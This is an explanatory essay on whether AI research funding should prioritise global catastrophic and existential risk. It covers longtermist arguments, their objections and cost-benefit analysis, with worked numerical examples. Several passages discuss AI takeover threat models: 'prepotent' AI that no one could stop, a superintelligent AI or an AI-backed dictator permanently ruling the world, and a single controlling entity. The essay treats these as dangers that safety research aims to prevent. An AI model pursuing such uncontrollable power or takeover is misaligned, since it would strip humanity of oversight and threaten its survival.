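# Directing AI research toward reducing global catastrophic risk and serving the long-term future

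## What directing AI research toward catastrophe and the long term means

Directing AI research toward catastrophic risk and the long-term future is a proposal about how to spend the money, labour and computing power that go into artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters, among them researchers and some charitable funders, want a larger share to go to preventing disasters on the scale of human civilisation and to goals that matter over centuries. They would take that share from near-term applications: uses of AI whose main benefits should arrive within years, and which developers usually choose for those benefits. Software that plans delivery routes or reads X-rays is typical. A long-term application is one that people choose for effects they expect to last a century or more. (The term has nothing to do with the "long-horizon" tasks of AI agents, which last hours or days.)

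The call to direct AI research this way grew out of a small literature on human extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed machine intelligence and nanotechnology alongside nuclear war as threats to humanity's whole future. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in part to study such threats, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined for AI researchers how twenty-nine lines of research might each help humanity survive. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. Owe and Baum (2021), in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, extended the call from survival to the distant future. Grant programmes for resilience, the capacity of societies to withstand and recover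 from shocks, followed in 2026.

### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that severely harms human civilisation worldwide. United States law has defined the term similarly since December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate and threats from emerging technologies.

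Writers disagree about how many deaths make a catastrophe global. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the early collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage, according to a review of the book by Baum (2009). Other writers require the death of a tenth or even a quarter of humanity. An influenza pandemic that killed 20 million people would meet the first threshold but fall short of the others by a factor of forty or more, so two people who both say they work on global catastrophes may mean very different events. Baum also gives the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. By that definition, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills 800 million people is as large a risk as the certain loss of 800,000 lives a year.

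An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most global catastrophes would not be existential, because they would leave survivors who could rebuild. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe on every definition above except the one that requires a quarter of humanity to die. But more than seven billion people would remain, with their libraries, farms and universities, and if they recovered, the pandemic would not count as existential.

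Nuclear war is harder to classify, because whether it is existential depends on what happens afterwards. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a war that is existential even though humanity survives, because it survives only in small numbers at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. She also gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery, which might involve few deaths.

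Humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, so Greaves counts only premature extinction as a catastrophe. She also points out that our descendants evolving into another species would not be a disaster in itself, provided they kept the intelligence and capacity for well-being that make human survival matter.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts the possibilities by reference to technological maturity, his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest attainable:

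- Human extinction comes before humanity reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation leaves humanity alive but short of maturity for good, through a collapse without recovery, repeated collapses or a plateau.
- Flawed realisation brings maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination follows a maturity that offered good prospects, which later events destroy.

If progress plateaued without any disaster recognisable as a global catastrophe, Bostrom would still call the result existential.

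Greaves points out that if an event counts as existential only when it permanently destroys most of the future's value, nobody can classify it at the time. Someone who lived through a global totalitarian takeover, for example, could not know whether the regime would last forever or fall in fifty years. She therefore tentatively prefers a definition based on expected value, under which an existential catastrophe is roughly an event that lowers the expected value of the future about as much as premature extinction would. This definition suits people who allocate research money, since they have only probabilities to work with.

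Some users of the term avoid the difficulty by restricting it to extinction. The U.S. Code defines an "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction, which excludes Greaves's examples of stunted survivors and permanent dictatorship. Critch and Krueger also concentrate on extinction because, they say, the survival of the species is a fairly definite outcome that almost everybody wants, whereas thinking about the wider range of catastrophes that AI might cause involves a great deal of speculation. They set aside futures in which people survive without flourishing, partly to avoid an argument about which futures those are. They think many of the principles that would prevent extinction would also prevent lesser catastrophes.

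*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's distinction between catastrophic and existential risk puts historical mass violence in the less serious category of catastrophe, and that genocide, as an attack on one group, can never count as existential. This describes the scheme accurately. Bostrom's 2013 diagram grades risks by scope, from one person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, and it lists genocide as local in scope and "crushing" in severity. He could reply that the scheme only measures how much of the future is lost. But he also holds that an existential risk is more serious than any other risk of equal probability, so the classification does rank risks, and readers who reject that ranking have reason to be wary of the vocabulary.

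### Two aims that can come apart

Reducing catastrophic risk and serving long-term goals are different aims, although the proposal combines them. Suppose an AI tool helps doctors treat patients in a pandemic that would otherwise kill a tenth of humanity and then end. The tool might save tens of millions of lives. But if civilisation would have recovered anyway, the tool may make little difference to the world three centuries later. A donor with no interest in the distant future could still be glad to fund it.

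Research on AI for settling space is aimed at the long-term future. Owe and Baum favour it because the warming Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, after which anything from Earth can survive only elsewhere. But working on it now would do little about a pandemic or a nuclear war in the next few decades.

Reducing catastrophic risk and serving the long-term future overlap when a catastrophe would be permanent, because extinction would rule out every long-term goal. Owe and Baum accept this overlap, since they hold that long-term sustainability requires the present generation to keep human civilisation intact. A person can therefore support preventing extinction for either reason. The two aims lead to different recommendations mainly about disasters from which humanity would recover and projects whose benefits lie centuries away.

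### Four kinds of work

If this priority were widely adopted, it could benefit work on making AI itself safer, using AI against other hazards, using AI to improve forecasts and agreements, and building applications for the distant future.

Safety research tries to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Critch and Krueger are most concerned about harm from what they call prepotent AI, a technology that, once deployed, would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop. It would not need to be generally more intelligent than people. They note that a virus can kill a far more intelligent host by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Critch and Krueger expect that most unstoppable changes on a planetary scale would be fatal to people unless someone took great care to prevent that, because people need a narrow range of temperature,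 air, water and food.

Their agenda begins with how one person can understand, instruct and control one AI system, then moves on to many people and many systems. One of its research directions is calibrated confidence. If a system is calibrated, about 90 per cent of the statements to which it assigns a probability of about 90 per cent are true. With a reliable method for producing calibrated confidence, a developer could estimate how likely a new system was to be safe before releasing it, and could make a running system act cautiously or shut down when its confidence fell.

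AI can also help against hazards it didn't cause. Owe and Baum point to its uses against global warming and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, in medical analysis and in robots that supported social distancing. Such work resembles near-term application, since the tools exist and the benefits begin at once. It belongs under the priority when people choose it because of the size of the disaster it makes less likely. Owe and Baum see a further benefit, which is more time to design advanced AI carefully. People have a reason to hurry its development because it might remedy other threats, even though it might also be a threat itself. Progress against pandemics and warming by other means would weaken that reason.

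Better forecasts and agreements would help against many hazards. Critch and Krueger quote a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny on why societies neglect extinction risks: people estimate the probabilities of unprecedented events badly, policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration, and those who pay to reduce the risk gain no perceptible private benefit. Their twenty-nine research directions include AI that assists human deliberation. They also argue that if parties with different interests could oversee AI systems together, research teams would have less incentive to compete in ways that make development unsafe.

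Bostrom gives a reason to care about the quality of forecasts in particular. An analysis that finds a tiny risk may itself be wrong, and the chance of an error can matter more than the finding. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that the study has one chance in a thousand of containing a hidden flaw, and that the disaster has a probability of one in a hundred if it does. The overall probability is then

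(0.999 × 0.000000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000, some ten thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of the risk lies in the possibility of a mistake. A tool that found flaws in such studies would be worth more here than one that added decimal places to them.

Applications for the distant future are the most speculative of the four. Owe and Baum name expanding civilisation into space and caring for the resources it will need over the long run. They also want people to have time to reflect on the purpose of expansion before beginning it, which is some reason to think that this work can wait, unlike preventing an irreversible catastrophe.

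### Research, application and deployment

Research produces knowledge and methods, an application uses a method for a chosen purpose, and deployment releases a working system into the world. A funder who directs research controls only the first stage.

Critch and Krueger show how good research can lead to a bad deployment. In their example, a breakthrough lets one person reliably delegate tasks to one AI system. Companies copy it and release many such systems, each serving a different customer. The systems then interact with one another and with many people, which the original research did not address. If they are powerful enough as a group, the resulting errors could be dangerous. The research remains useful to anyone who later studies groups of systems, and the harm comes from releasing the product before that study is done. Critch and Krueger add that societies usually correct premature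 releases through experience, but nobody could learn from an error that causes extinction.

Critch and Krueger also list less dramatic side effects. Developers who trust a safety method may become more willing to race, and a method that works on weak systems may give false assurance about strong ones. Critch and Krueger concede that it is very difficult to forecast whether a line of research will raise or lower the risk to society, but they hope researchers who keep the possible harms in mind can still steer their work as it develops.

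### Priority as a claim about the margin

Calling this work a priority is a claim about its marginal value, which is the good that the next unit of money, labour or computing power would do. This differs from the average good done so far. For example, AI for medical imaging may have done far more good per dollar to date than AI for pandemic forecasting. But if investors have already funded the best imaging projects while good forecasting projects lack money, the next million dollars may still do more good in forecasting.

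Suppose a budget is divided into *x* for catastrophe and the long term and *y* for near-term applications, and let *S*(*x*) and *N*(*y*) be the good done by each amount. Moving a dollar from near-term applications to catastrophe and the long term is an improvement as long as *S*′(*x*), the extra good from one more dollar there, exceeds *N*′(*y*), the equivalent for near-term applications. As money moves, the best remaining projects usually get worse on the side gaining money and better on the side losing it, so the transfer should normally stop well before near-term work has lost all its funding. The same reasoning applies to people, since a field with plenty of money and few researchers able to use it may gain more from one trained scientist than from another grant.

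Advocates differ over how much priority AI research should give to existential risk and the long-term future. Critch and Krueger say explicitly that they are not arguing for existential safety as an overriding ethical priority, and they do not rank their own research directions. Owe and Baum ask the field of AI to make the distant future "a major priority" but say this does not mean ignoring the present. Bostrom goes further, saying that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. Under his proposed rule, maxipok, such a person would maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls maxipok a rule of thumb and an aid to prioritisation, since there are other moral ends.

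His case rests mainly on how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. But where the next dollar should go also depends on how much it would reduce the probability of that loss. New money may do more good against a smaller danger with an obvious remedy than against a vast one that nobody knows how to reduce.

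## The argument from future generations

The most ambitious case for this priority rests on the interests of people who do not exist yet. It applies longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral consideration and, in its strong form, the decisive one. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the strong form in *The case for strong longtermism*. They define the far future as starting about a hundred years from now, and their claim covers the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career a graduate enters. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years.

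Applied to AI research, the argument has five premises:

1. A life counts equally whatever its date.
2. The future may hold a very large number of lives.
3. Some catastrophes would prevent nearly all of those lives.
4. Directed AI research can make such a catastrophe less likely.
5. No near-term use of the money does as much good per dollar.

Greaves and MacAskill name three weak points in their case: the cost-effectiveness figures for particular projects, our ignorance of distant effects, and the reliance on small probabilities of enormous gains. All three affect the last two premises, but the earlier premises are also less secure than they look.

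### Equal weight for future lives

Owe and Baum hold that a person has the same intrinsic value whether they live in 2021, 2151 or 22021. They defend this with a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing when they will live, and so would have no reason to favour one period over another.

The thought experiment gives a good reason not to impose burdens on people who will live later. It gives weaker support to the claim that it would be bad if those people never lived, because everyone behind the veil already knows that they will exist at some time. The argument from future generations depends on this second claim, since extinction would prevent the people of 2151 from existing rather than make them worse off.

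A person can also reject equality across time by adopting a pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Economists often discount later benefits because later people may be richer or because the benefits may never arrive, but these reasons are compatible with equality. With a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year, a life *t* years from now has a weight of 1/1.01^*t*, which is about 1/21,000 after a thousand years. For a steady population, all future years together weigh as much as 100 undiscounted years, so whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million makes little difference to the total.

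Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. They reply that moral philosophers almost universally reject such a preference. Economists are more divided. In a survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent of academic specialists in discounting endorsed a zero rate. Some philosophers propose that people are permitted to favour their contemporaries, much as they are permitted to favour their friends. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would reduce the weight of the far future enough to undermine their argument.

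Person-affecting views are a more serious obstacle. On these views an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. The deaths in an extinction would be terrible, but the absence of later generations would not add to the loss, because nobody would exist to suffer it. Greaves and MacAskill answer with a different example, in which a superintelligent AI, or a dictator who controls one, takes over the world for as long as civilisation lasts. A huge population might exist either way, and research that made the takeover less likely would improve the lives in it. That can count as a gain on most person-affecting views, although on the narrowest ones two futures that contain different people cannot be compared. The answer also works for readers who expect future lives to be bad on average and so see no benefit in prolonging the species.

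However, the answer narrows the programme to AI safety and policy. Work whose only long-term effect is to prevent extinction, such as preparing for the worst pandemics, is no longer a priority. Greaves and MacAskill also note that the population under such a regime might consist almost entirely of AI systems, so the gain may depend on whether those systems are conscious.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that many people don't believe the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on that claim, and turn to cost-benefit arguments that count only people alive today.

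### How much a catastrophe would take away

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasts that long and stays on Earth, with 10 billion lives a century, 100 trillion people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as their most restricted estimate. Their main estimate is 10^24 lives, because they give some credence to the settlement of other planets and to conscious digital minds. A settled Milky Way could hold 10^36 biological lives, so a credence of 0.01 per cent in that future adds 10^32 to the expected number. By contrast, a 50 per cent credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number.

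The evidence for these durations is weaker than the figures make it seem. Greaves and MacAskill cite a calculation that humanity, having survived for 200,000 years, can expect at least 87,000 more if only natural causes of extinction are considered. Comparisons with other mammals also concern natural hazards. Neither method measures the risk from engineered pathogens or advanced AI, the hazards that most worry longtermists.

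The usual starting point for the third premise is a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984, between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone (retold in Thorstad 2023, *High risk, low reward*). Parfit thought the second war many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

Suppose the survivors of the first war took ten centuries to rebuild. Even if 100 billion people would otherwise have lived during those centuries and none of them did, the loss would be a thousandth of the 100 trillion lives that extinction would prevent. The argument from future generations therefore gives much less support to research on disasters from which humanity would recover than to research on preventing extinction.

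Advocates can still count the chance that recovery fails. Shulman and Thornley report estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. On those figures, about one such war in fifty would cause an existential catastrophe. One-fiftieth of 100 trillion lives is 2 trillion, still far more than the number of people now alive. So the longtermist case for preventing nuclear war remains strong, but only if Ord's ratio is about right, and there are no observed cases to check it against.

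### What research today can change

An invented example makes the last two premises easier to test. Suppose that one billion dollars of AI research lowers the risk of extinction this century by 1 in 10 million, and that each later century holds 10 billion lives. Over 10,000 safe centuries, the expected gain is

10,000 × 10,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 10,000,000 lives,

at a cost of 100 dollars each. Greaves and MacAskill take insecticide-treated bednets against malaria as their benchmark for near-term good, at about 4,000 dollars for each life saved. The research in the example looks forty times better.

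Their own estimate for AI is higher. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and they suppose that a billion carefully spent dollars would have a 1 per cent chance of preventing one that would otherwise happen. The spending would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the figure in the invented example. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports this estimate.

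Much depends on this guess about the number of future lives. Assuming 100 trillion, a figure that leaves out space settlement and digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill calculate that 100 dollars saves the equivalent of 100 lives through AI safety, 0.02 through pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 through further searches for large asteroids. The same sum spent on bednets saves 0.025. On this assumption, AI safety is the only one of the three that saves more lives per dollar than bednets, but it also has the least data behind it.

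Even a real reduction in risk might lose its importance as time passes. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, states the difficulty precisely. Let *S* be some desirable state of the world, such as just government, and let O₁ and O₂ be two things a person could do now. The choice matters to year *t* only as far as it changes the probability that the world is in *S* that year:

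|Pr(*S*ₜ given O₁) − Pr(*S*ₜ given O₂)|.

This gap may be large a century from now and negligible after a million years, because so much else will have happened by then. If it shrinks faster than the stakes grow, most of the difference in expected value lies in the near future. Tarsney cites evidence that expert political and economic forecasts are often poor and get worse at longer range. He knows of no set of forecasts made more than a century ahead that could be scored for accuracy.

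Greaves and MacAskill look for lasting effects in what they call persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Permanent rule by an AI system could be another. Research that makes a bad persistent state less likely has an effect that need not fade.

This is a good reply for extinction itself, but survival is much less stable than extinction. If researchers save humanity in 2050, a different disaster may destroy it in 2150, in which case their work would have added one century. Tarsney built two models of how such benefits fade over time, one in which humanity spreads through space and one in which it stays on Earth at a steady size. He found that the longtermist case looks robust for someone who maximises expected value and is willing to act on minuscule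 chances of astronomical benefits. On some plausible views of the facts, though, its advantage depends heavily on those minuscule chances.

Cluelessness is the worry that people cannot judge the far-off effects of their actions even in expectation. Some forms of this worry are easy to answer. A trip to the shops may change who meets whom, and so which people live centuries later, but nobody has any reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad. Greaves and MacAskill therefore treat these effects as cancelling out. They say AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and it would be too pessimistic to suppose that the research is no more likely to succeed than to make matters worse.

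That may be so, but a slight tendency to succeed is not enough. Suppose the research in the invented example has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by the stated amount and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then only 2 per cent of the original figure, and the cost per life saved rises from 100 dollars to 5,000, which is more than it costs to save a life with bednets. Critch and Krueger think it is very difficult to forecast whether a line of AI research will raise or lower the risk.

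Greaves and MacAskill also consider would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and never thought of the scientific revolution. People today may be overlooking something just as important. They answer that a sensible person reserves some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of, and that it can still be reasonable to choose the best of the known options. This defends the choice as rational, but it gives little reason to trust the estimate. Medieval longtermists could have done this too, and they would still have misjudged whether their main project did good or harm.

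Another form of the worry is that the evidence may support only a wide range of probabilities. If bednets do more good at one end of that range, then perhaps neither bednets nor work on AI risk is the better option. Greaves and MacAskill describe an end of the range that they consider unreasonable, where the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent and a billion dollars removes 0.001 per cent of that chance. With 100 trillion future lives, this comes to 100,000 dollars per life saved. They admit they are surer that nobody should adopt such figures outright than that a range should exclude them.

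When it is unclear which interventions would help the far future, Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research to find out, or investing the money until a good opportunity appears. To show that nothing can be done for the far future, a critic would have to be nearly certain that neither option would ever lead to a worthwhile intervention. This argument supports studying the question, but it is not evidence that any particular AI project already deserves funding.

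### Long odds and the comparison with bednets

Suppose someone must choose between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Philosophers call following expected value in such cases fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

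They give two replies. One draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who consider a series of gambles, each offering a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize than the last. Someone who always trades one gamble for the next ends up a fanatic. To avoid this, they must at some step refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however large the prize, and Beckstead and Thomas show that this refusal leads to strange results in other cases.

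The other reply is that the probabilities aren't so small. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles, and nobody thinks them fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for a billion dollars of AI safety work, 1 in 100,000, is larger. But the reply is weaker for smaller sums. They calculate that a donor who gives 10,000 dollars might change the risk by one in ten billion, and they allow that someone worried about fanaticism could accept the argument for societies and reject it for individuals. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, likewise suggest that the case may be more robust for institutions. The reply fails for the invented example even when a whole society is acting, because 1 in 10 million is smaller than the cyclist's risk.

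Someone could accept all the calculations and still deny that anyone has a duty to act on them. On some moral theories, tiny benefits to each of many people never add up to a strong moral claim, and each future person's prospects improve only slightly. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would excuse people from voting or from reducing their carbon emissions. They concede that choosing not to fund bednets may mean letting identifiable people die, which their examples don't involve.

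Bednets are a limited benchmark because premise five covers every near-term use of the money. A near-term application of AI would be easier to beat than bednets if it did less good, and harder if it did more. The 4,000-dollar figure also leaves out any long-run effects of saving people from malaria. Greaves and MacAskill admit that bednets could turn out to be the best way to help the far future, though they think this unlikely.

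Their comparison also depended on how neglected AI safety and policy were at the time, when the one major foundation focused on these areas gave them under 30 million dollars a year. They were unsure whether their conclusion would hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects. Accordingly, Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe the standard case as limited to a small set of risks, in a small set of choices, at the present margin.

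### If the danger never passes

The 100-dollar figure in the invented example came from 10,000 safe centuries. Suppose instead that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every later century. The expected number of further centuries is then

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The same billion dollars saves 4,000 expected lives, at 250,000 dollars each. Bednets now save about sixty times as many lives per dollar, although the research lowers this century's risk as much as before.

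Thorstad makes this into a general objection. If each century has value *v* and each carries the same extinction risk *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, whatever the value of *r*, so safety work this century is worth at most *v*, the value of one century of human life. Halving a 20 per cent risk removes ten times as much danger as halving a 2 per cent risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long, so the two are worth the same.

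The value of a cut of fixed size, such as one percentage point, is *fv*/*r*, so it falls as the risk rises. It is a hundred times lower when the risk is 20 per cent than when it is 0.2 per cent. (With a 20 per cent risk, this formula attributes five centuries to the research, because Thorstad also counts the present century as lost if catastrophe strikes. The example would then come to 200,000 dollars a life.) Many people who work on catastrophic risk believe both that the danger is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad argues that, without some further assumption, the first belief undermines the second.

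He tests whether other assumptions would make reducing the risk more valuable. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth half of the present century. If it grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries, compared with nearly 50,000 when the risk is 0.2 per cent. If every century has the same value, lowering the 20 per cent risk by 10 per cent in all of them would still be worth only five-ninths of a century.

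In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) uses similar reasoning against Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad points out that the figure assumes humanity would otherwise last for a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an extinction risk below two in a million per century. This seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require enormous improvements in safety over a vast period that people now alive don't control.

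Work on any one danger also achieves less when others could still cause extinction. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed a 250-billion-dollar biosecurity programme that would lower biological risk by 1 per cent, and one of their models put the cost at 18 to 50 dollars per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this with a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century and got 7,100 to 20,000 dollars. When the programme helped only in its own century, the range was 35,000 to 100,000 dollars. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about 100 dollars.

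Catastrophe research may still be a good use of money despite these results. If a billion dollars of AI safety work lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, and humanity can expect four more centuries, then the work is worth 400,000 lives, at 2,500 dollars each. That still beats bednets, though by less than a factor of two. Thorstad allows that work on existential risk could be quite valuable at the present margin. But his objection removes the astronomical advantage, so a modest error in the 1 in 100,000 figure, which nobody has measured, could reverse the comparison with bednets.

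The assumption of a constant high risk is also open to challenge. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks an often-used figure of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of that figure, humanity could expect about a hundred further centuries rather than nine or ten. In the invented example, research overtakes bednets only at 250 further centuries, or a constant risk of about 0.4 per cent a century.

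The stronger reply is that the risk itself is uncertain. The same piece quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent a century and gives a 10 per cent probability to 10,000 safe centuries. The expected number of further centuries is then about 1,000, and the cost in the example falls to roughly 1,000 dollars a life. Nearly all of the value now comes from a possibility that this person thinks is unlikely. Ten per cent is not a tiny probability, but anyone who accepts this reply must explain why the figure is 10 per cent rather than one in a million.

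### The time of perils

The most common reason for optimism is the time-of-perils hypothesis that catastrophic risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that a civilisation might gain the power to destroy itself before it had the wisdom to refrain. If the hypothesis is right, research that helps humanity survive the dangerous years also protects everything that comes after them.

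Thorstad agrees that the hypothesis could save the longtermist case, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table uses an invented example to show how demanding these conditions are. The extinction risk is 20 per cent a century during the perils and 0.1 per cent afterwards, and the research lowers only this century's risk, by 1 in 10 million.

| Centuries of peril, including this one | Further centuries expected | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
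|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 5 | 412 | 412,000 | $2,400 |
| 10 | 138 | 138,000 | $7,300 |
| 20 | 18 | 18,000 | $55,000 |
| 50 | 4 | 4,000 | $250,000 |

Research does better than bednets only if the perilous period lasts seven centuries or less. The risk after that period matters just as much. If it settled at 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, research would cost about 12,500 dollars per life saved, even if the perilous period lasted only two centuries.

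So the hypothesis needs positive support, and Thorstad finds the usual arguments for it inconclusive. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, becoming more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a world government that cared about everyone would have at most twenty times as large a stake in preventing extinction as each of those countries has now. That increase is far too small to produce the fall in risk that the hypothesis requires.

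Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument. In his model, existential risk at time *t* is

δₜ = δ*C*ₜ^ε *H*ₜ^−β,

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people grow richer, additional consumption means less to them and survival means more, so a well-run society moves workers into safety. Under suitable conditions the risk then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Those who fear engineered pandemics and advanced AI blame new technology, which also goes into safety measures and can make them dangerous. A system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can deflect one towards it. The model's good outcome also depends on societies dividing their resources optimally, whereas each country would rather leave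 the cost of global safety to others.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad sees little reason to think that a colony on Mars would stop an AI system able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they would take millennia to establish, too late to end the time of perils soon.

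Advanced AI might itself end the time of perils. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside as too large for his paper, but it is the one that matters most for AI research. Making AI safe would not be enough to end the period. Ord attributes 10 percentage points of his one-in-six total to AI. If research removed that part for good and the other hazards stayed as they are, about 7 per cent a century would remain, and humanity could expect some fourteen further centuries. For a longer future, AI would also have to keep the other hazards under control for thousands of years, perhaps by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage them, as Bostrom has suggested. Such an entity would need much the same power and permanence as the AI-backed dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill want research to prevent.

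## The argument from people alive today

A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would be terrible for the people it killed, regardless of its effect on later generations. Some economists and philosophers therefore use the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and clean air to argue for more prevention. Their calculations don't depend on how long humanity might last, so Thorstad's objection about the dangers of later centuries doesn't apply to them. But the calculations still require an estimate of how much a given sum of money would reduce the risk.

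### Where longtermism asks too much

Shulman and Thornley, whose chapter appeared in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), think the argument from future generations demands too much. If the loss of all future people outweighs everything else, then even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies extreme sacrifices by people now alive. A government that accepted this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that carried even a very small risk. It might build permanently isolated colonies deep underground, where residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley expect such a government would lose the support of most of its citizens.

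A longtermist doesn't have to go that far. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and that a state may demand only limited sacrifices from its citizens, just as people who value foreigners' lives equally rarely want to give away most of the national income. But a finance ministry would still need a rule for deciding how much added safety would justify spending a billion dollars, and cost-benefit analysis provides one.

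Shulman and Thornley also think that governments would give up little by using cost-benefit analysis. Many of the best measures against extinction are cheap ways of saving lives in the near term, and further measures add less and less because they overlap. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. They conclude that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They do not measure how quickly the returns diminish, so their view that the difference would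 be small is a judgement.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the dollar figure regulators use to value small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death on average, so that is the value of a statistical life in this example. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was 11.8 million dollars, within a range of about 7 million to 16.5 million.

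Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics to get about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is steady. On these figures, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

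They propose a ten-year package of prevention that they expect to cost less than 400 billion dollars, and they assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, each American's chance of death falls by at least 0.055 points. That saves

330,000,000 × 0.00055 = 181,500 American lives

in expectation. At the lowest official value, 7 million dollars, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays all the costs at once and receives the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year. This leaves 646 billion dollars. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share, 517 billion dollars, still exceeds the cost.

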